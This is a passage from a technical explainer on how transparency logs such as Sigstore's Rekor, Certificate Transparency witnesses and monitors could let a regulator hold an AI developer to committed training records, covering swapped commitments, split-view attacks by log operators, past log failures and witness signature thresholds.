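That log is Rekor, part of Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software. Sigstore's *Rekor* describes the log as a ledger of signed metadata about how software was made. Anyone can submit to the public instance, which has an availability target of 99.5%, and organisations can also run their own.

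Arden would use it roughly as follows. It writes the commitment c into a small file and signs the file with Sigstore's software. The software creates a new key, and Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, issues a certificate that ties the key to one of Arden's accounts, such as an email address. The certificate is valid for about ten minutes, after which Arden can throw away the key. The software then uploads the file's hash, the signature and the certificate to Rekor, while Arden keeps the file. Arden should sign the small file and not the provenance record, because signing the record would put an unsalted hash of it in the log.

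Version 2 of Rekor suits Arden better than version 1. According to Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* (2025), version 2 processes submissions in batches, so a response takes a few seconds, but the log returns an inclusion proof on upload. This gives Arden a proof that a website's certificate never contains.

Version 2 is also a much simpler log. It launched with two types of entry: *hashedrekord*, for a file's hash and signature, and *dsse*, for signed statements about a file, known as attestations. Sigstore dropped nine others, including one for RFC 3161 timestamp tokens. The *dsse* type is also falling out of use. According to Sigstore's *Rekor evolution*, clients now log attestations as *hashedrekord* entries too, so that they no longer have to send the whole statement to the log. This helps developers who want to keep a statement confidential, though a commitment fits *hashedrekord* anyway.

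Version 2 no longer returns a signed time with each entry, as version 1 did, so Arden has to get the time from a separate timestamp authority, such as the public one Sigstore runs. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing*, which documents how the company's AICR software uses the log, states that AICR refuses to sign to version 2 without a configured timestamp authority, because nobody could verify the result.

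The date is then only as reliable as the timestamp authority, but the log provides a check on it. Suppose a dishonest authority gives Arden a token in November dated 9 March. Arden's entry would still sit among the November entries. If an outsider had saved a checkpoint in April covering 40 million entries, and Arden's was number 55 million, the entry could not have been in the log at that point. If Arden's entry was instead number 35 million, an inclusion proof against the April checkpoint would show that it existed by then. The regulator would have to trust the outsider about when they saved the checkpoint, but would not have to trust any timestamp authority.

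Version 2 of the public log is divided into yearly instances, the first named log2025-1. Sigstore freezes each instance soon after the next one opens, so Arden cannot keep adding entries to the same instance indefinitely. NVIDIA adds that the old entries remain as archived static files. Version 2 has no search function and no direct way to look up an entry by its hash. Sigstore discourages users from computing inclusion proofs later and tells them to store the original proof alongside the file and its signature.

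So Arden needs to keep quite a lot for the next ten years:

- the provenance record and its salt
- the small file with the commitment
- the signature and Fulcio's certificate
- the inclusion proof and the checkpoint it leads to
- the timestamp token
- the public keys of the log, Fulcio and the timestamp authority, with evidence that they were the right keys at the time

Sigstore's software puts most of this into a single file called a bundle. The keys come separately, and a company could easily forget to save them, because the software fetches them automatically for as long as Sigstore publishes them. The collection also needs a fresh timestamp now and then, as any signed token does.

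Arden also has to request version 2 explicitly. In October 2025 Sigstore expected to make it the default within months, but it now says that the public service will keep version 1 as the default "for the foreseeable future". Version 2 and the move to post-quantum cryptography both require changes to the software that signs and verifies, and the project would like its users to go through this only once. Version 2 is already running in production, and the main verification tools support it. NVIDIA did not wait for the default to change, and a developer that starts logging training records today needn't wait either, because it has no old software to update.

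### Many commitments, one opening

None of this prevents swapping. If Arden logs two rival commitments in March, both get valid inclusion proofs, and Arden can still open whichever it prefers. Because the public log is free, Arden could even log a hundred commitments, covering every figure that might be useful later.

Arden at least cannot remove the other commitment from the log, and the evidence remains there for anyone who knows to look for it. But the log has a huge number of entries, so the regulator needs a way to tell which are Arden's.

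The obvious remedy is to tie entries to an identity. Before training starts, Arden and the regulator agree on one account, such as provenance@arden.example, and the regulator announces that it will ignore commitments signed by anyone else. Each Rekor entry made this way contains a certificate with the account's name, so all of Arden's valid commitments carry the same name. Arden would gain nothing from a second commitment under another account, because the regulator would not accept it in November.

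Numbering helps the regulator match entries to models. Arden's small file could contain the commitment, the model's name, a serial number and the hash of the previous file. These files reveal nothing about the training data or the compute, so Arden can show all of them to the regulator while keeping the records closed. If the log has three entries under Arden's account and Arden presents files 1 and 2, one file is missing. The regulator has to compare the files with its own count from the log, because Arden could create two files with the number 1 and show only one.

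Someone has to read every entry to get that count, which is the job of a monitor. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* emphasises that logging an entry does not make it trustworthy, and that much of the benefit is lost if nobody looks at new entries. Trail of Bits, a security company, has been improving rekor-monitor, a free program that checks that the log has stayed append-only and sends an alert when an entry appears under a chosen identity.

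Until recently, it was hard to watch the log for entries under a particular identity. NVIDIA wanted to do this for the identity that signs its software releases, but version 1 of Sigstore's log offered no way to search for that kind of identity. NVIDIA had to read the entire log, and its scan ran about 50 times slower than the log grew. Version 2 serves entries in bundles of 256, which makes reading about a hundred times faster, so a single process can keep up. This is probably the best reason for a regulator to insist on version 2. For version 1, Sigstore released a searchable copy of the log as a public dataset in August 2025. The copy is useful for a first look, but searching it provides no proof that the results are complete.

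Most people who run monitors want to detect someone else misusing their signing system. Sigsum, a log for signed checksums, advertises this use, saying that if a checksum appears that you did not expect, you know someone has compromised your system. In Arden's case, the account holder is the one under suspicion and will not report itself, so the regulator has to run a monitor or pay someone to do it. The bank could run one too, since the log is public.

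A log-backed map, a data structure Google has described, would make the search unnecessary. It stores one current value for each key and derives every value from a log of changes. The key could be the name of Arden's model and the value its latest commitment. Anyone could then look up the model and get a proof that this was the current commitment. A correction in April would replace the old value in the map, but both values would remain in the log. Monitors would still have to check that the operator had applied the changes correctly. Rekor does not offer such a map, although Sigstore plans to replace the old search function with an index that users can verify.

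### When the account holder says "that wasn't us"

The agreed account has to exist for as long as a dispute is possible, but companies change their names, get bought and let domain names lapse. An agreement with Arden also might not cover a subsidiary that does part of the training.

Stolen accounts are a more awkward problem. Suppose the regulator finds a second commitment under Arden's account and asks to see the record. Arden replies that an intruder must have made the entry, and that it has neither the record nor the salt. The regulator cannot tell from the log whether this is true, because the log would contain the same entry either way.

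A flaw that became public on 3 December 2026 makes this excuse more plausible for entries up to now. According to *No, not RSA-2048*, by the software security company Chainguard, Sigstore accepted a degenerate public key for Ed25519, a widely used signature method. Under that key, a signature could pass as valid for any file. Because of how Sigstore handled timestamps, someone who had stolen a single login token could keep producing valid signatures in the victim's name forever, even though the certificate was supposed to expire after ten minutes. Chainguard found the flaw with the help of AI and reported it on 22 November. Sigstore's maintainers fixed it the same day in the Go, Rust and Python versions.

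The flaw was in how Sigstore checked keys and signatures. The flaw did not involve the hash tree, so nobody could have used it to change or remove an entry in Rekor. It is also unrelated to the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI have found. But it shows that the label on an entry is weaker evidence than the entry's position in the log. A regulator that relies on old entries should verify their signatures again with the corrected software.

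The best protection against the stolen-account excuse is probably to require Arden to run its own monitor and report, within, say, a week, any entry it does not recognise. If Arden does not report an entry made in March, it cannot blame an intruder for it in November. An honest developer would want to know about an intruder that soon anyway.

### What AI tools put in logs today

Few AI tools so far use transparency logs for training records. The closest is *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), a prototype from Intel that follows a model through data preparation, training, evaluation and deployment. At each step, a program hashes all the inputs and outputs and uses a key from trusted hardware to sign a statement about what happened. Each statement also includes the hashes of earlier statements about the step's inputs, so someone can trace a finished model back to its data. A modified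 version of Rekor stores the statements. In tests on fine-tuning two fairly small language models, Atlas increased training time by less than 8%.

The links between statements could help expose Arden's missing stage. If Arden had trained the model for a while outside Atlas and then brought the weights in, the first logged step would start from weights with no recorded history, and a regulator could ask where they came from. Under Arden's own commitment, by contrast, the record begins wherever Arden chose.

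However, Spoczynski and colleagues assume that the log operator is honest. They worry mainly about cloud companies that train models for others and sites that distribute them, though they also consider developers who omit information to get around regulation. They expect model vendors to run some of the logs. If Arden ran the log that its regulator relied on, the regulator would have to assume that Arden was honest, which would remove most of the protection. A log that Arden does not control would serve the regulator better. The public Rekor would accept hashes of Atlas's statements, but not the statements in their current form, because Atlas relies on an entry type that Intel added.

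*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) has the training platform write the record instead of the developer. The developer uploads a model, a dataset and some settings. The platform then does the training, hashes all the files and signs a list of what went into the model, called an AI bill of materials. The developer therefore cannot omit a stage that ran on the platform. Producing the list took about 0.4 seconds, whether the training took 13 seconds or almost four minutes. However, the developer cannot run its own code, and the prototype handles only simple classification and regression tasks. A developer of Arden's size seems very unlikely to accept these limits.

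AIBoMGen does not use a log yet. The platform signs every list with one key, and Vandendriessche and colleagues mention Sigstore and Rekor only as future work. Without a log, a platform operator who wanted to help a customer could sign a second list for the same model with a different dataset, and nobody else would know that there were two. Adding a log would create little overhead, since each list needs only one entry, and it would protect against swapping more than any other improvement they propose.

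Signing finished models is much further along. In April 2025 Sigstore announced version 1.0 of a model-signing tool it had developed with NVIDIA, the security company HiddenLayer and the Open Source Security Foundation. NVIDIA's model catalogue adopted model signing that July, and an add-on for Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, checks a model's signature. A company that downloads a model can use these tools to confirm that its files are the ones the publisher signed.

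The company learns nothing from this about how the publisher trained the model, and Spoczynski and colleagues note that model signing would need additional mechanisms to track a model's full history. But the two kinds of evidence can be combined. If Arden's provenance record contains the hash of the final weights, and Arden signs the same weights when it delivers them, a customer can connect the model it received to the record that Arden committed to in March. The bank in the example can't do this because it buys access to a model that stays on Arden's servers, so it has no weights to hash.

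## Split views: one log shown in two versions

Inclusion and consistency proofs tie Arden's entry to a checkpoint, but they do not show that everyone has the same checkpoint. An operator who colludes with Arden can therefore give the regulator and the bank different trees, and both will pass all of the log's checks.

### Two trees that both pass

Take the log of seven entries again, with Arden's commitment as the fifth. In the regulator's tree, entry 5 commits to the record with 9.2 × 10^24 operations and has the hash h5. In the bank's tree, entry 5 commits to the record with 1.1 × 10^25 operations and has the hash h5′. The other six entries are the same in both. The operator signs two roots:

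R7 = H(h1234 || H(H(h5 || h6) || h7))

R7′ = H(h1234 || H(H(h5′ || h6) || h7))

The regulator and the bank get the same inclusion proof, h6, h7 and h1234, and each uses it to compute the root in its own checkpoint. If they both saved a checkpoint when the log had four entries, their consistency proofs also verify, because the two trees were still identical at that point.

The operator needs almost no extra computation or storage to maintain the second tree. In a log with a billion entries, two trees that differ in one entry share every hash except the 30 or so on the path from that entry to the root.

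A split view also defeats the monitor meant to catch swapping. The regulator's monitor reads every entry in the regulator's tree and finds only one commitment under Arden's account. *Aggregation-Based Gossip for Certificate Transparency* (Dahlberg, Pulls and colleagues, 2018) describes the same attack on websites. The browser's tree includes a fraudulent certificate, but the monitor's tree omits it, so the website's owner does not learn of it.

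The operator's main difficulty in maintaining a split view is telling who is asking. It can easily choose which tree to show a regulator's monitor that connects from a government network address, but it has to guess if the monitor connects through an anonymity network such as Tor. Dahlberg and colleagues use this technique in their own design, and a regulator could already do the same.

### Why the operator can never merge the trees

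Computer scientists studied this problem years before anyone built a certificate log. In *Building secure file systems out of Byzantine storage*, Mazières and Shasha (2002) designed a way for people to share files on a server they don't trust. In slides of the same title, Mazières points out that administrators and contractors often have access to data they don't need, and that backups don't help against tampering nobody has noticed.

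No design can let users notice all misbehaviour at once. If the server hides Alice's latest change from Bob, Bob sees exactly what he would see if she had not made it. Mazières and Shasha settled for a weaker guarantee, fork consistency, under which a server that has hidden a single change by Alice from Bob can never again show either of them the other's later work without being detected. *Secure Untrusted Data Repository (SUNDR)*, by Li, Krohn and colleagues, presents a working file system with this property that performed about as well as an ordinary network file system.

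Consistency proofs give a log the same property. Suppose an eighth entry arrives and the operator wants to bring the regulator and the bank back together under one root, R8. The regulator will accept R8 only if it contains h56, which was part of R7. The bank will accept it only if it contains h56′ = H(h5′ || h6), which was part of R7′. The operator would therefore need

H(h1234 || H(h56 || h78)) = H(h1234 || H(h56′ || h78))

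Since h56 and h56′ differ, this would be a hash collision.

The operator therefore has to keep the regulator and the bank on separate versions of the log for as long as either might check, which in Arden's case could be ten years. It has to add every later entry to both trees and sign two versions of every later checkpoint. Freezing the log at the end of the year doesn't help, because the archived copy can match only one of the trees.

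The regulator and the bank can expose the split by comparing checkpoints once. If both checkpoints cover seven entries, they have two different roots, both signed by the operator, and can prove the fraud to anyone, whereas a false token from a timestamp authority may leave no such evidence. If the checkpoints differ in size, they can ask for a consistency proof, which the operator cannot produce. The operator might claim an outage, but anyone who has downloaded the entries behind the larger checkpoint can compute what the smaller root should have been.

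### Two minutes at Venafi

A real log has split in this way, apparently by accident. Venafi, a company that sells software for managing certificates, ran one of the logs that Chrome accepted. It kept the log's backups in Amazon's S3 storage service, which failed on 28 February 2017. Venafi published this timeline in the mailing list thread that Ayer (2017), in *Venafi has produced inconsistent STHs*, had started:

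| Time (GMT) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 16:42 | Checkpoint for 90,155 entries, the last before the split |
| 17:36 | Last successful backup |
| 18:42 | Checkpoint for 90,167 entries |
| 18:55 | Amazon's system automatically shuts down the server |
| 22:23 | A new server, restored from the old backup, publishes a checkpoint for 90,161 entries |
| 22:25 | Venafi notices and stops the server |
| 22:32 | Venafi publishes a correct checkpoint for 90,167 entries |

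Of the twelve certificates the log had added since 16:42, the restored tree contained only six, and four of those were in different positions. For instance, the certificate at position 90,157 in the restored tree is at position 90,160 in the correct one. The restored tree, which was smaller, would have done less harm if it had matched the beginning of the correct tree.

Nine monitors received the bad checkpoint. One belonged to Andrew Ayer, who runs the monitoring service Cert Spotter. Less than two hours later, Ayer posted both checkpoints to a public mailing list, along with the invalid consistency proof that Venafi's server had returned. Two of Google's monitors missed the bad checkpoint because they had fetched checkpoints just before and just after it was served. A monitor that fetches a checkpoint every ten minutes has a one in five chance of doing so during a given two-minute window.

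### Should an honest accident end a log?

Ryan Sleevi, who worked on Chrome, proposed disqualifying the log. Ben Laurie, one of the designers of Certificate Transparency, disagreed. He argued that the system needs future versions of a log to contain everything that past versions did. Adding only at the end is the easiest way to guarantee this, but Venafi could apparently show that the correct log contained every certificate from the bad tree. He also argued that no log can be perfectly reliable and that disqualification is very expensive for the operator. If the log stayed trusted, other people's software would just have to ignore one checkpoint that somebody had checked by hand.

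Ayer replied that the system is attractive because software can check it without human judgement. The bad checkpoint had a valid signature and would keep circulating, so any monitor that encountered it would raise another alarm. Cert Spotter was already rejecting everything Venafi added because the new entries did not produce the expected root. Monitors that didn't check hashes were worse off because they had silently missed several certificates. Ayer also pointed out that a malicious operator could show Google a complete tree, show the monitors a censored one and, if caught, blame a technical problem.

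Sleevi largely agreed with Ayer and was uncomfortable with asking everyone to change their software at short notice. Then, on 13 March, Venafi had another accident when a new server could not find its backup, started with an empty database and published a checkpoint for a log with no entries.

The next day Sleevi (2017), in *Upcoming Log Removal*, announced that Chrome would stop treating the log as qualified from 28 March. This affected fewer than 2,000 certificates. Promises embedded in certificates could still count towards the number Chrome required if the log had signed them by 18:42 on 28 February. Sleevi praised Venafi for disclosing so much. According to Venafi, Chrome 59 added the company's second-generation log in June.

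Laurie seems to have been right that the accident did not lose any certificates. But Ayer's rule is better for Arden's regulator. An operator colluding with Arden would give the same explanation about a backup, and the regulator would have to rely on the operator's own records to check it. A log that has split should be retired, whatever the reason. Entries from before the split are still good evidence, because both trees contain them.

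This rule is hard on an innocent developer who happened to use the wrong log. Websites face the same risk, which is why their certificates carry promises of inclusion from more than one log. Arden could likewise put its commitment in two logs, provided the regulator agrees beforehand on which two and treats a commitment that appears in only one as a warning sign.

### Twenty-three failures in ten years

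Ayer, in *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, counts 23 failures between 2016 and 2025, of which 16 were fatal to the log:

| Failure | Number | Fatal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Certificate promised but never added | 6 | 6 |
| Certificate added too late | 5 | 0 |
| Outage lasting several days | 5 | 3 |
| Inconsistent checkpoint | 4 | 4 |
| Lost data, inconsistent entry or stolen signing key | 3 | 3 |

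The most common cause was a design in which the log immediately signs a promise to include a certificate but adds it to the tree later. Ayer attributes six failures to this design and thinks it probably caused four more. In some cases the log accepted certificates faster than it could add them, and in others it lost them. Ayer recommends that a log not respond until it has signed and stored a new checkpoint.

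Another six failures came from keeping the log in a conventional database. A log never needs to change or delete an entry, so it can store its data in numbered files that nobody rewrites. Databases are also harder to restore than these files after a crash, and Ayer attributes Venafi's split to a botched recovery.

Inconsistent checkpoints also came from configuration mistakes. In 2016 the certificate authority Izenpe used its production log's signing key for a test log, so the same key signed two different trees. Sleevi (2016) announced in *Upcoming CT Log Removal* that Chrome would drop the log for presenting conflicting views. In 2020 another operator connected a test log to its live system's data store, which ruined two logs. Ayer recommends a locking mechanism from Sunlight, a newer log program, that detects reused keys and stops two servers from writing to the same log. Ayer estimates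 that the recommended changes would have prevented 12 to 18 of the 23 failures.

They would do little against a dishonest operator, who could turn off the lock. But they matter for Arden's regulator because every accidental split makes it more believable when a dishonest operator later claims that a deliberate split was an accident. If accidental splits were very rare, people would be right to suspect fraud whenever a split occurred.

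Sometimes a log fails without anyone making a mistake. agwa.name's *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021), also by Ayer, describes how a single wrong bit ended the Yeti 2022 log. On 30 June 2021 Cert Spotter downloaded the log's 65,569,149 entries, computed the root and found that it didn't match the one in the checkpoint. Ayer traced the problem to entry 65,562,066, computed the entry's correct hash, and flipped each bit of the hash in turn until one version fitted the tree. The wrong bit was the lowest bit of the first byte, which a hardware error or a cosmic ray had probably flipped before the operator signed the checkpoint.

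The operator could not repair the flipped bit. It would have needed either a certificate that matched the wrong hash, which nobody can produce, or a second checkpoint for the same number of entries, which would have been a split view. If the flipped bit had been in the hash of Arden's commitment, Arden's inclusion proof would have failed. Arden should therefore check the proof on the day it arrives, while Arden can still submit the commitment elsewhere.

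Ayer's list shows that honest operators break the rules every year or so, and that outsiders notice. The slides attribute one failure to a security compromise and none to a dishonest operator. But the list contains only failures that somebody detected, so operators could have shown people false trees several times without appearing on it. Venafi gave its bad checkpoint to anyone who asked, including professional monitors. An operator helping Arden would give the false checkpoint to one bank, which may never compare it with anything.

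### Why browsers never gossiped

The designers of Certificate Transparency expected browsers to catch split views by gossip, which means passing checkpoints to one another and checking that they agree. The original design left the method for a later document. Nordberg, Gillmor and Ritter (2018), in *Gossiping in CT*, a draft for the IETF, tried to supply it with three methods:

- A browser keeps the signed promises it receives from a website and hands them back on a later visit. The website then passes them on to auditors, who check whether the logs kept them. If someone impersonated the website for a while, the real one eventually receives the evidence.
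- Browsers leave checkpoints with the websites they visit and pick up checkpoints that others have left, much as bees carry pollen.
- A browser sends everything to an auditor that its user trusts.

Privacy made this difficult. Sharing a promise reveals which website the browser visited. Sharing checkpoints is also risky, because if a log shows someone a rare checkpoint, other websites can recognise that person by it. The draft therefore lets browsers share only recent checkpoints, and only from logs that don't issue them too often.

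Browsers also have no natural way to find each other. The IETF abandoned its draft, and Rescorla knew of no browser that had implemented gossip. Educated Guesswork notes that Apple's messaging service does use gossip to check its list of users' keys. This is easier because the phones already exchange messages.

Dahlberg and colleagues tried to detect split views without involving browsers. In their design, routers and other network equipment copy any unencrypted checkpoints that pass through them, and a separate machine later asks the log, over an anonymity network, to prove that the checkpoints are consistent. Simulations using 20 days of measurements suggested that equipment at a few well-connected networks would protect a large share of internet users. The design cannot protect someone if the attacker controls their whole connection. It also needs browsers to fetch checkpoints unencrypted,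 for example through the domain name system, and Chrome seems to have dropped its plans to do that.

Monitors have had more success. According to agwa.name, Graham Edgecombe set up the first public server for exchanging checkpoints, and Ayer's company SSLMate opened the second in March 2017. A small program called ct-honeybee fetches the current checkpoint from every log and sends it to both servers, and volunteers have run it on devices around the world. This makes it risky for an operator to show different trees to different countries, but it does not catch a tree shown only to one bank.

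The obstacles that stopped browsers hardly apply to training records. Arden has few customers, and they and the regulator can easily find each other. The regulator could publish each checkpoint it relies on. The bank would have to remember to compare its own, but the comparison would take only a few seconds.

### What Chrome does instead

Chrome relies on the sampled checks of signed promises against Google's records and does not compare checkpoints. Google's *Opt-in SCT Auditing* described the initial version, for users who agreed to share data. In *Chrome's next stage of SCT auditing*, DeBlasio (2021) proposed extending it to everyone who had not turned off Safe Browsing, Chrome's protection against dangerous websites. DeBlasio (2023) confirmed in *How does the certificate transparency check in Chrome work?* that users who have turned off Safe Browsing get no auditing.

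Chrome's engineers told Lehmkuhl (2024, *Questions about SCT Auditing in Chrome*) that the browser samples one connection in 10,000. With default settings, it can send Google at most three full reports in total, to limit how much Google learns about one person. Most users make few audits or none.

An attacker who intercepts 100 of one person's connections has at most about a 1% chance of encountering an audit, while one who intercepts 100,000 connections across many people can expect about ten audits. DeBlasio similarly told Lehmkuhl that the auditing works for noticing when logs misbehave by accident but is not an effective tool against a targeted attack. The auditing had recently detected a log called Sabre 2025h1 adding certificates too late.

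The audit can catch a split view in which a certificate is in the tree that a user would see but missing from Google's, because Google will not recognise the promise. The audit cannot catch the split that Ayer described in 2017, where the operator shows Google the complete tree and gives the censored one to the website owner's monitor.

An attacker on the web rarely needs a split view, because a dishonest log can promise to add a certificate and then leave it out. Arden's regulator and bank both demand inclusion proofs, which rules out this easier attack, so split views matter more for training records than they do for websites today.

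### Monitors that sign together

Kong, James and colleagues conclude in *CTng* (NDSS security conference, February 2026) that Certificate Transparency still has no working check on whether a log shows everyone the same tree. Requiring promises from two logs helps, but the certificate authority chooses the logs and may be colluding with them. They propose that monitors agree on each checkpoint before any browser relies on it.

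Time is divided into periods, and in each period a log sends its new certificates and a signed root to all the monitors. The monitors then do the following:

1. Each monitor forwards the first valid root it receives to the others.
2. It waits to see whether a different root arrives from the same log for the same period.
3. If one does, the two signed roots prove that the log cheated, and the monitors jointly sign a notice saying so.
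4. If none does, and the certificates match the root, the monitor adds its share to a joint signature.

The design allows for up to f corrupt monitors out of at least 2f + 1. The joint signature needs f + 1 shares, so at least one comes from an honest monitor.

A long enough wait before signing prevents a split. Suppose a message between two honest monitors takes at most 5 seconds, and the log sends one root to monitor A and a different root to monitor B. A forwards its root immediately, so B must receive the different root within 5 seconds, or A's root would reach B first. B also forwards its root immediately, and A receives it at most 5 seconds later. If every monitor waits 10 seconds before signing, two honest monitors can never sign different roots. The wait must be longer when some monitors can reach others only through intermediaries.

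Browsers would download the jointly signed roots about once a period, and each certificate would carry an inclusion proof instead of a promise. Browsers would no longer need to ask anyone about a particular website, which would avoid the privacy problem with gossip. The monitors would also distribute lists of revoked certificates, so an authority could not tell some users that a certificate was valid and others that it wasn't.

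Tests used 32 monitors and 400,000 certificates an hour, roughly the real worldwide rate. When the system had to tolerate three corrupt monitors, the last honest monitor finished in about 33 seconds. When the system had to tolerate eight, it took 67 seconds, or 35 with a more efficient way of distributing the data. Kong and colleagues count 13 organisations that run monitors today, which would be enough to tolerate six corrupt ones.

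These tests used artificial certificates on virtual machines, and Kong and colleagues leave a complete formal proof of security for later. The guarantee also depends on honest monitors reaching each other in time. With help from enough corrupt monitors, an attacker who cut A off from B for longer than the wait might get both roots signed. For the web, the bigger obstacle is probably that certificate authorities, logs and browsers would all have to change.

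A log for training records would need only independent parties who countersign a checkpoint after checking that it does not conflict with an earlier one. It has no browsers to update or certificates to revoke.

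## Witnesses that countersign the log

A witness is an outside party that remembers the last checkpoint it signed for a log and countersigns a new one only if the new tree extends the old. The regulator and the bank decide in advance which witnesses they trust and how many signatures a checkpoint needs. Gossip exposes a split view only after somebody has relied on it, but with witnesses, an operator who wants to show the bank a second tree must first get enough of them to sign it.

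### From checkpoint to countersignature

The procedure follows an open specification, the *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*. Take the log of seven entries again. A witness has signed the checkpoint with root R7, and an eighth entry arrives. The operator sends the witness the old size (7), the new checkpoint with the operator's own signature, and a consistency proof, which here consists of h7, h8, h56 and h1234. The witness then does the following:

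1. It looks up the log's name and checks the operator's signature. It refuses logs it does not know.
2. It compares the old size in the request with the size it last signed. If they differ, it replies with the size it has on file, so that the operator can send the right proof.
3. It combines h7, h56 and h1234, which must give R7. With h8 added, the same hashes must give the new root, R8.
4. It saves the new checkpoint, and only then signs it together with the current time.

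Suppose the operator submits the bank's tree, in which entry 5 is the hash of a different record. If that tree also has eight entries, the sizes match but the roots differ, and the witness refuses to countersign it. If it has nine, no proof can connect it to R8 without a hash collision. The witness can keep the refused request, which contains the second tree signed by the operator and may be evidence of fraud.

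A witness could undo these protections by handling two requests at once. Suppose it last signed a checkpoint of size 100, and requests for sizes 110 and 120 arrive together. It checks both against 100, saves and signs 120, then saves and signs 110. Its saved size is now 110, so the operator could get it to sign different entries in positions 111 to 120. The specification therefore requires the witness to compare the sizes and save the new checkpoint in a single step that no other request can interrupt.

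Running a witness takes very little equipment, because it stores one checkpoint per log and never downloads the entries. The largest proof it has to accept is 63 hashes, or about 2 kilobytes. The first time a log contacts a witness, however, the witness has nothing to compare the tree with and signs whatever arrives, so it can't vouch for what the log looked like before then.

### What the signature does and does not mean

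A witness never checks whether the entries are true. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* gives the example of a log for firmware, the software built into devices, where a witness could not tell whether an entry describes a legitimate version. In Arden's case, the witness would sign a tree containing the hash of a record that omits 1.8 × 10^24 operations. It would also sign a tree containing two rival commitments from Arden, since both are new entries at the end of the log. The regulator still needs a monitor to find the second commitment, and the witnesses make sure the monitor reads the same log the bank relies on.

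Under *Transparency Log Cosignatures*, the companion specification, a witness's signature means only that the signed tree was the largest consistent tree the witness had seen for that log at the given time. A witness may promise more, for example that it has also copied the entire log. That would be useful for training records, where the evidence may be needed after the log's operator is gone.

The time in each witness's signature also makes backdating harder. Suppose Arden's commitment is in a checkpoint with seven witness signatures, all dated 9 March. If at least one of those witnesses is honest and has an accurate clock, the commitment existed by the latest of the seven times. To get a false date, Arden would have to corrupt all seven witnesses rather than a single timestamp authority.

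### The idea in 2015

*Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015) proposed witnesses for any service whose signing key is worth stealing, including certificate authorities, timestamp services and software updates. A thief with such a key can sign a false statement and show it to only one victim. If the victim's software requires signatures from many witnesses, the thief must either control that many witnesses or show the false statement to an honest one.

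The victim's software can check the signatures without contacting anyone. This avoids the privacy problem that stopped browsers from gossiping, and it works even when the attacker controls the victim's internet connection.

Syta and colleagues wanted thousands of witnesses, which would make a list of separate signatures very long. Their protocol, CoSi, merges the signatures into one of roughly 100 bytes, and in tests it collected 8,000 signatures in about two seconds. Adding it to a Certificate Transparency log took a 315-line code change. Today's logs use only a few witnesses and attach each signature separately, which Syta and colleagues considered practical for tens or perhaps a few hundred witnesses.

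They also imagined witnesses that do more checking and might refuse to sign if a software company published two different files for the same version. Such a witness could refuse a second commitment from Arden with the serial number 1. But it would have to read the entries and apply each log's rules, while a witness that does neither can serve thousands of logs with few resources. The people building witnesses today have chosen the simpler kind, which seems right as long as somebody runs the monitors.

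### How many signatures are enough

Suppose there are n witnesses, f of them dishonest, and everyone requires k signatures. An honest witness signs at most one of two conflicting trees. A dishonest witness signs both. The most signatures the operator can collect for the two trees together is therefore

(n − f) + 2f = n + f

The operator needs k signatures on each tree, so a split view is impossible if

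2k > n + f

With a rule of 5 out of 8, the operator needs ten signatures to get two different trees countersigned. If one witness is dishonest and signs both trees, the operator can get only nine. If two are dishonest, the operator can get ten by showing one tree to three of the honest witnesses and the other tree to the remaining three. The rule therefore tolerates one dishonest witness. A rule of 7 out of 10 requires fourteen signatures, and three dishonest witnesses bring the total to only thirteen, so it tolerates three.

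Möller, a Sigsum developer, came to the same answer for 5 out of 8 in a message to the project's mailing list. But the table in that message gives 6 as the minimum for eight witnesses, because Möller also wants the log to keep working if the dishonest witnesses refuse to sign anything. That requires k to be no more than n − f. Setting f to n − k, the largest number of refusals the rule can survive, turns the condition into

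k > 2n/3

For eight witnesses this gives 6, and for ten it gives 7, as in the table. The two kinds of tolerance work out as follows for some possible rules:

| Signatures required | Dishonest witnesses that still cannot split the log | Witnesses that can refuse or be offline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 of 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 of 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 of 8 | 1 | 3 |
| 6 of 8 | 3 | 2 |
| 7 of 10 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 of 10 | 5 | 2 |

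Möller points out that four witnesses are the minimum for any redundancy. With three, one dishonest witness can split the log if two countersignatures are required, or block it if all three are required.

Kong and colleagues' monitors can work with a smaller share because they compare roots before signing. Witnesses respond immediately, without communicating with each other, so the operator can keep two honest witnesses on different trees indefinitely. Only the number of signatures required prevents it from using both trees.

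Arden's regulator should probably require 8 of 10 witnesses rather than 7. If three witnesses are offline, the higher threshold delays Arden's proof by a few hours, which hardly matters for a training record, whereas an unnoticed split view could decide the dispute.

### A keyserver with three witnesses

In *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, Valsorda adds a log and witnesses to a small keyserver that anyone can use to look up a person's public key by email address. The keys are for age, a program that encrypts files. A dishonest keyserver could give one person a false key and let an attacker read what that person encrypts. So the server logs every key it accepts, and the lookup program rejects a key unless it comes with an inclusion proof and a checkpoint signed by at least two of three witnesses.

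All of this took fewer than 500 lines of code. The witness step took 43 of those lines and adds less than a second to registering a key. The lookup program has the public keys of the log and the witnesses built in, so it can verify a proof offline. People use the program exactly as they did before.

The three witnesses belong to TrustFabric (the Google team that develops much of the software for transparency logs), the VPN company Mullvad, and Geomys, which also runs the keyserver. By the formula above, a threshold of 2 out of 3 tolerates no dishonest witnesses, so if Geomys were dishonest, it could split the log by itself. It would show one tree to TrustFabric and another to Mullvad, and have its own witness sign both. This matters little in a demonstration, but Arden's regulator should not count a witness that the log's operator runs, because a dishonest operator would make its witness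 dishonest too.

Rekor entries contain the account name, so rivals can see when and how often Arden commits to something, which Arden may care about. The keyserver solves this problem by replacing each email address in the log with the output of a verifiable random function, a kind of hash that only the server can compute but anyone can check. Someone who knows the address can ask the server for the output and then search the log for it. A log for training records could hide developers' names in the same way and still let the regulator count each developer's entries.

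### When customers accept fewer signatures than monitors

A log's operator might let customers accept a tree signed by only 3 of 10 witnesses, so that the log can keep issuing proofs when several witnesses are offline. The operator could then split the log even if all ten witnesses are honest, by showing three of them a tree with Arden's second commitment and the other seven a tree without it. The bank would receive the first tree with three valid signatures, and the regulator's monitor would receive the second with seven.

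Monitors therefore have to ask for more. If customers require c signatures and monitors require m, the same counting argument gives

c + m > n + f

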